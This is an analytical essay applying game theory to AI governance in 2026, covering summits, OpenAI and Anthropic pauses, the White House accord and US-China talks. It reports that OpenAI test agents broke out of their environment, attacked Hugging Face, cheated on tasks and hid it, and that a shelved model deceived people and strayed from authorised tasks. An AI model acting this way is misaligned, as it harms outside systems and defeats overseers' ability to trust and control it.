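Companies and governments have made many promises, and some companies have slowed themselves down. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a developer gives up nothing to help its rivals, although it may call on everyone to slow down. If the problem is trust, developers look for assurance and follow a rival that slows down first. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, governments do what benefits them at home. If Barrett is right, they promise little beyond what they already intended until a treaty rewards or penalises them. Because statements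 are compatible with all four views, the most useful evidence comes from sacrifices made without waiting for rivals.

### The summits of 2023 to 2025

Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning that the most capable systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a system that exceeded it. One of the 16, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Each company chose its own level and could change it without penalty, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

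The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, dealt less with safety and more with energy use, minority languages and economic opportunity. Its declaration had no legal force, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government found the text too vague on global governance and national security. Signing would have constrained either country very little, so fear of losing a race does not explain the refusals well.

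*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares these summits with the early UN climate conferences. The first met in Berlin in 1995, several years before scientists strongly agreed that people were warming the planet, and led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later. Perlo concludes that governments can start drafting binding rules before they settle how dangerous AI is. He also notes that only a few countries control the most advanced computing, whereas a climate treaty has to include countries such as India, Russia and Brazil.

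The AI summits compare poorly with climate diplomacy. Climate negotiators agreed on binding targets about five years after adopting a framework convention, and retreated to voluntary targets only after the binding ones had disappointed. The AI summits had moved away from binding rules within 15 months, without having tried any.

### OpenAI pauses after an accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the agents had organised themselves to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing.

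On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request fits the view that the companies' problem is a lack of assurance about each other. Signing required little sacrifice from the employees, although many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

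OpenAI went further on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reported that it was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face attack, and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy.

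OpenAI paused alone, and later said that doing so had hurt its competitive position. The pause is probably the best evidence against the claim that no AI company will accept a disadvantage unless its rivals do too. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. A company whose systems attack outsiders risks lawsuits and lost customers, and those systems could attack its own computers next. Even in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take some safety precautions out of self-interest, because winning with an unsafe system may be worth nothing. A prisoner's dilemma therefore predicts too little caution rather than none, and a pause of a few weeks or months is compatible with that prediction.

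The accident seems to have mattered more than earlier warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the laboratory games by Milinski and Innocenti, early losses made players more generous only temporarily.

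At OpenAI the effect lasted at least into the autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI also did not make this decision conditional on its rivals' actions, and it gave up the October launch. However, few businesses would want to buy a model with those faults, so it is hard to separate restraint from ordinary quality control. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

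### Amodei's three steps

In the second week of September, Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown for the first time. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gained them even a year or two.

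His plan had three steps, and only one of them bound Anthropic:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's | Anthropic, which committed to it at once |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | AI companies in democratic countries, with government help |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance | The United States and other democracies |

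Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He was probably thinking of competition law. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and only a government can lift that restriction.

Anthropic offered to be open on its own but would accept common speed limits only if others did. A company that trusted its rivals too little to slow down alone would do this. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, because letting evaluators in would hurt it much less than falling behind.

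Before Amodei's essay, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). After the essay, he publicly supported pacing and said its downsides were worth accepting (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026)). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but did not take pacing to mean stopping. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

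Martin thinks the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would make no difference in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so if the companies do want it, Martin has described a stag hunt.

### Why endorsements are weak evidence

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may be no evidence of an intention to cooperate, even in a stag hunt. In the two-country race described earlier, a country that raced did better if its rival paused, in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, a company that secretly intends to race gains if it can persuade its rival to pause, so it would endorse pacing as warmly as a sincere company would.

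Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown. A leader may benefit if everyone slows down, because it keeps its lead. His call may still be sincere, since in the example from Roussel and colleagues' model the leading country wants to pause whatever its rival does. Support from the companies trailing Anthropic is harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead, though it required just as little of them.

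On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic had promised to do the same two months earlier. In a stag hunt, a player likewise cooperates after seeing its partner do so. Amodei has another explanation, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards.

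Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, to set this example, Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, and so draws others into both races. He thinks that is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are too low. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example to some extent from second place.

Fudenberg and Koh suggested putting evaluators inside companies to reveal secret advances sooner. OpenAI's assessors have the narrower job of examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which does not include telling Anthropic how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are. OpenAI came closer to disclosing that in November, when it published a record of how well its base models predict text. It proposed that companies use this measure, among others, to decide when a model needs stricter checks.

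From the same figures, METR calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The industry began to talk about pacing in 2026 too, but most of the companies' promises are too recent to have affected this trend.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei described a greater sacrifice by Anthropic, which had put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

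Some headlines described this as a pause in releasing the model, but Anthropic had not yet begun the main training run. Separately, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Customers kept access to all its existing models, including two released on 9 November.

Anthropic delayed its next Claude model without waiting for its rivals. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the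 lost time.

Anthropic's six-week delay is about 12 per cent of the shorter period that Amodei thought would make a large difference, and 6 per cent of the longer one. In the example with adjustable cuts, a country acting alone makes 10 per cent of the cut that would be best for everyone. The similar percentages are a coincidence, but the delay looks like the limited restraint that free-riding allows.

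Anthropic's rule on new models follows the same pattern. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes 120 days to build and work stops completely during the wait, the law would lengthen that to between 180 and 210 days.

| Wait | Extra time per generation |
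|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 75% |

In practice, the wait would slow a company less than this, since its researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic has accepted a small part of the delay on its own and asked governments to impose the rest on everyone.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the pause. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after several companies called for a slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, we would expect a company that holds back alone to suffer more than one that holds back with its rivals. But one morning's trading is weak evidence either way, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic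 little, or that better security would pay for itself.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics who said it was not a safe AI laboratory. The delay may have been partly a response to them. Amodei still rejected a complete stop to AI development, which some critics want, as both infeasible and undesirable.

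On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, and did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

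Earlier in November, Altman had told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would stay in control (EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026)). Until someone other than the developer judges that case, a company can meet the standard by convincing itself.

### Washington leaves it to the companies

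The US government could settle the conflict between American companies by imposing binding limits on all of them, but has chosen not to. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a signing event for an order on frontier AI because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed an order that relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily (Fortune, 2026).

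On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process.

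The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu. The companies had little to lose by signing, since two of them were already giving outsiders access or were about to, and any company could leave without consequence.

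Trump's reluctance fits the prisoner's dilemma, since he cited America's lead over China as his reason. It also fits the third view, because the companies he declined to regulate are rich, politically active and important to the American economy. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. A president might hesitate to slow that investment even if China had no AI industry.

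### What Trump and Xi put in writing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The White House included the hotline in a fact sheet, and Amodei welcomed it in a footnote. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an attack by runaway AI agents for a deliberate one, but it does not require either country to limit its AI development.

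The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

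Presidents Biden and Xi had more success on a narrower question in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their accounts of the meeting. In either case, the rule governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build more capable systems.

If the main problem is trust, these talks matter more than their modest results suggest. Abraham and colleagues argued that each country needs to know that the other sees the danger, and both leaders have now said publicly that AI needs some control. But a government that planned to race would say the same, for the reason Aumann gave. An agreement to let the other side inspect a data centre would be much stronger evidence, and neither government has announced one.

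### Declarations without the main players

Other governments have tried to organise an agreement themselves. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

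Barrett's theory predicts that a treaty can attract many members if it requires little of them. The Paris Call required little but still attracted few countries. The cost of testing can't have kept Google and Meta away, because both had agreed at the White House six weeks earlier to accept outside auditors. They may have objected to some other part of the text, or preferred not to join a European initiative that their own government was staying out of.

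Britain hopes to do better with the "Manchester Compact", which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will promote it in 2027 during its presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. According to Business Quarter, Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September.

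That order suggests that the British government does not want to bind itself before others do, unlike the five northern European countries that taxed carbon without a treaty. The government could equally be putting off a difficult bill. It may also think that its own law would achieve little, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks, to be set up within a year and backed by independent oversight. He spoke the day after COP31 ended without adopting its main text. Guterres can put the subject on the agenda, but the UN General Assembly cannot impose a limit on its members, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

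### Developers outside the agreements

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. The leading Chinese developers have not signed it, and many of them publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model if it proves dangerous.

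Open-weight models also give customers an alternative if pacing makes American ones more expensive or slower to improve. The Record reported on 20 November that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found that American businesses were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. If American restraint sent more customers to Chinese developers, the shift would resemble the leakage under Kyoto, when production moved to countries without targets. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, which would also suit American AI companies by excluding foreign competitors.

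The two countries disagree about how Chinese developers have stayed so close. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one reason among several.

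The answer affects how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In Gan's example, the follower catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. If the follower could learn nothing from the leader, it would need 30 months to catch up through its own research. Blocking distillation would prevent only some of this learning, because developers also learn from published papers and from each other's former employees.

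Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act, whose sponsors want exported chips to report their location. Inspectors could use the same feature to check compliance with a treaty. The other controls are harder to reconcile with building trust, because a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to win the race while asking China to slow down.

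An international limit on training could cover open-weight developers as easily as other developers, because they need the same scarce chips. Their absence from the American accord does not show that they would refuse an international limit. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though it risked no more by signing than they did.
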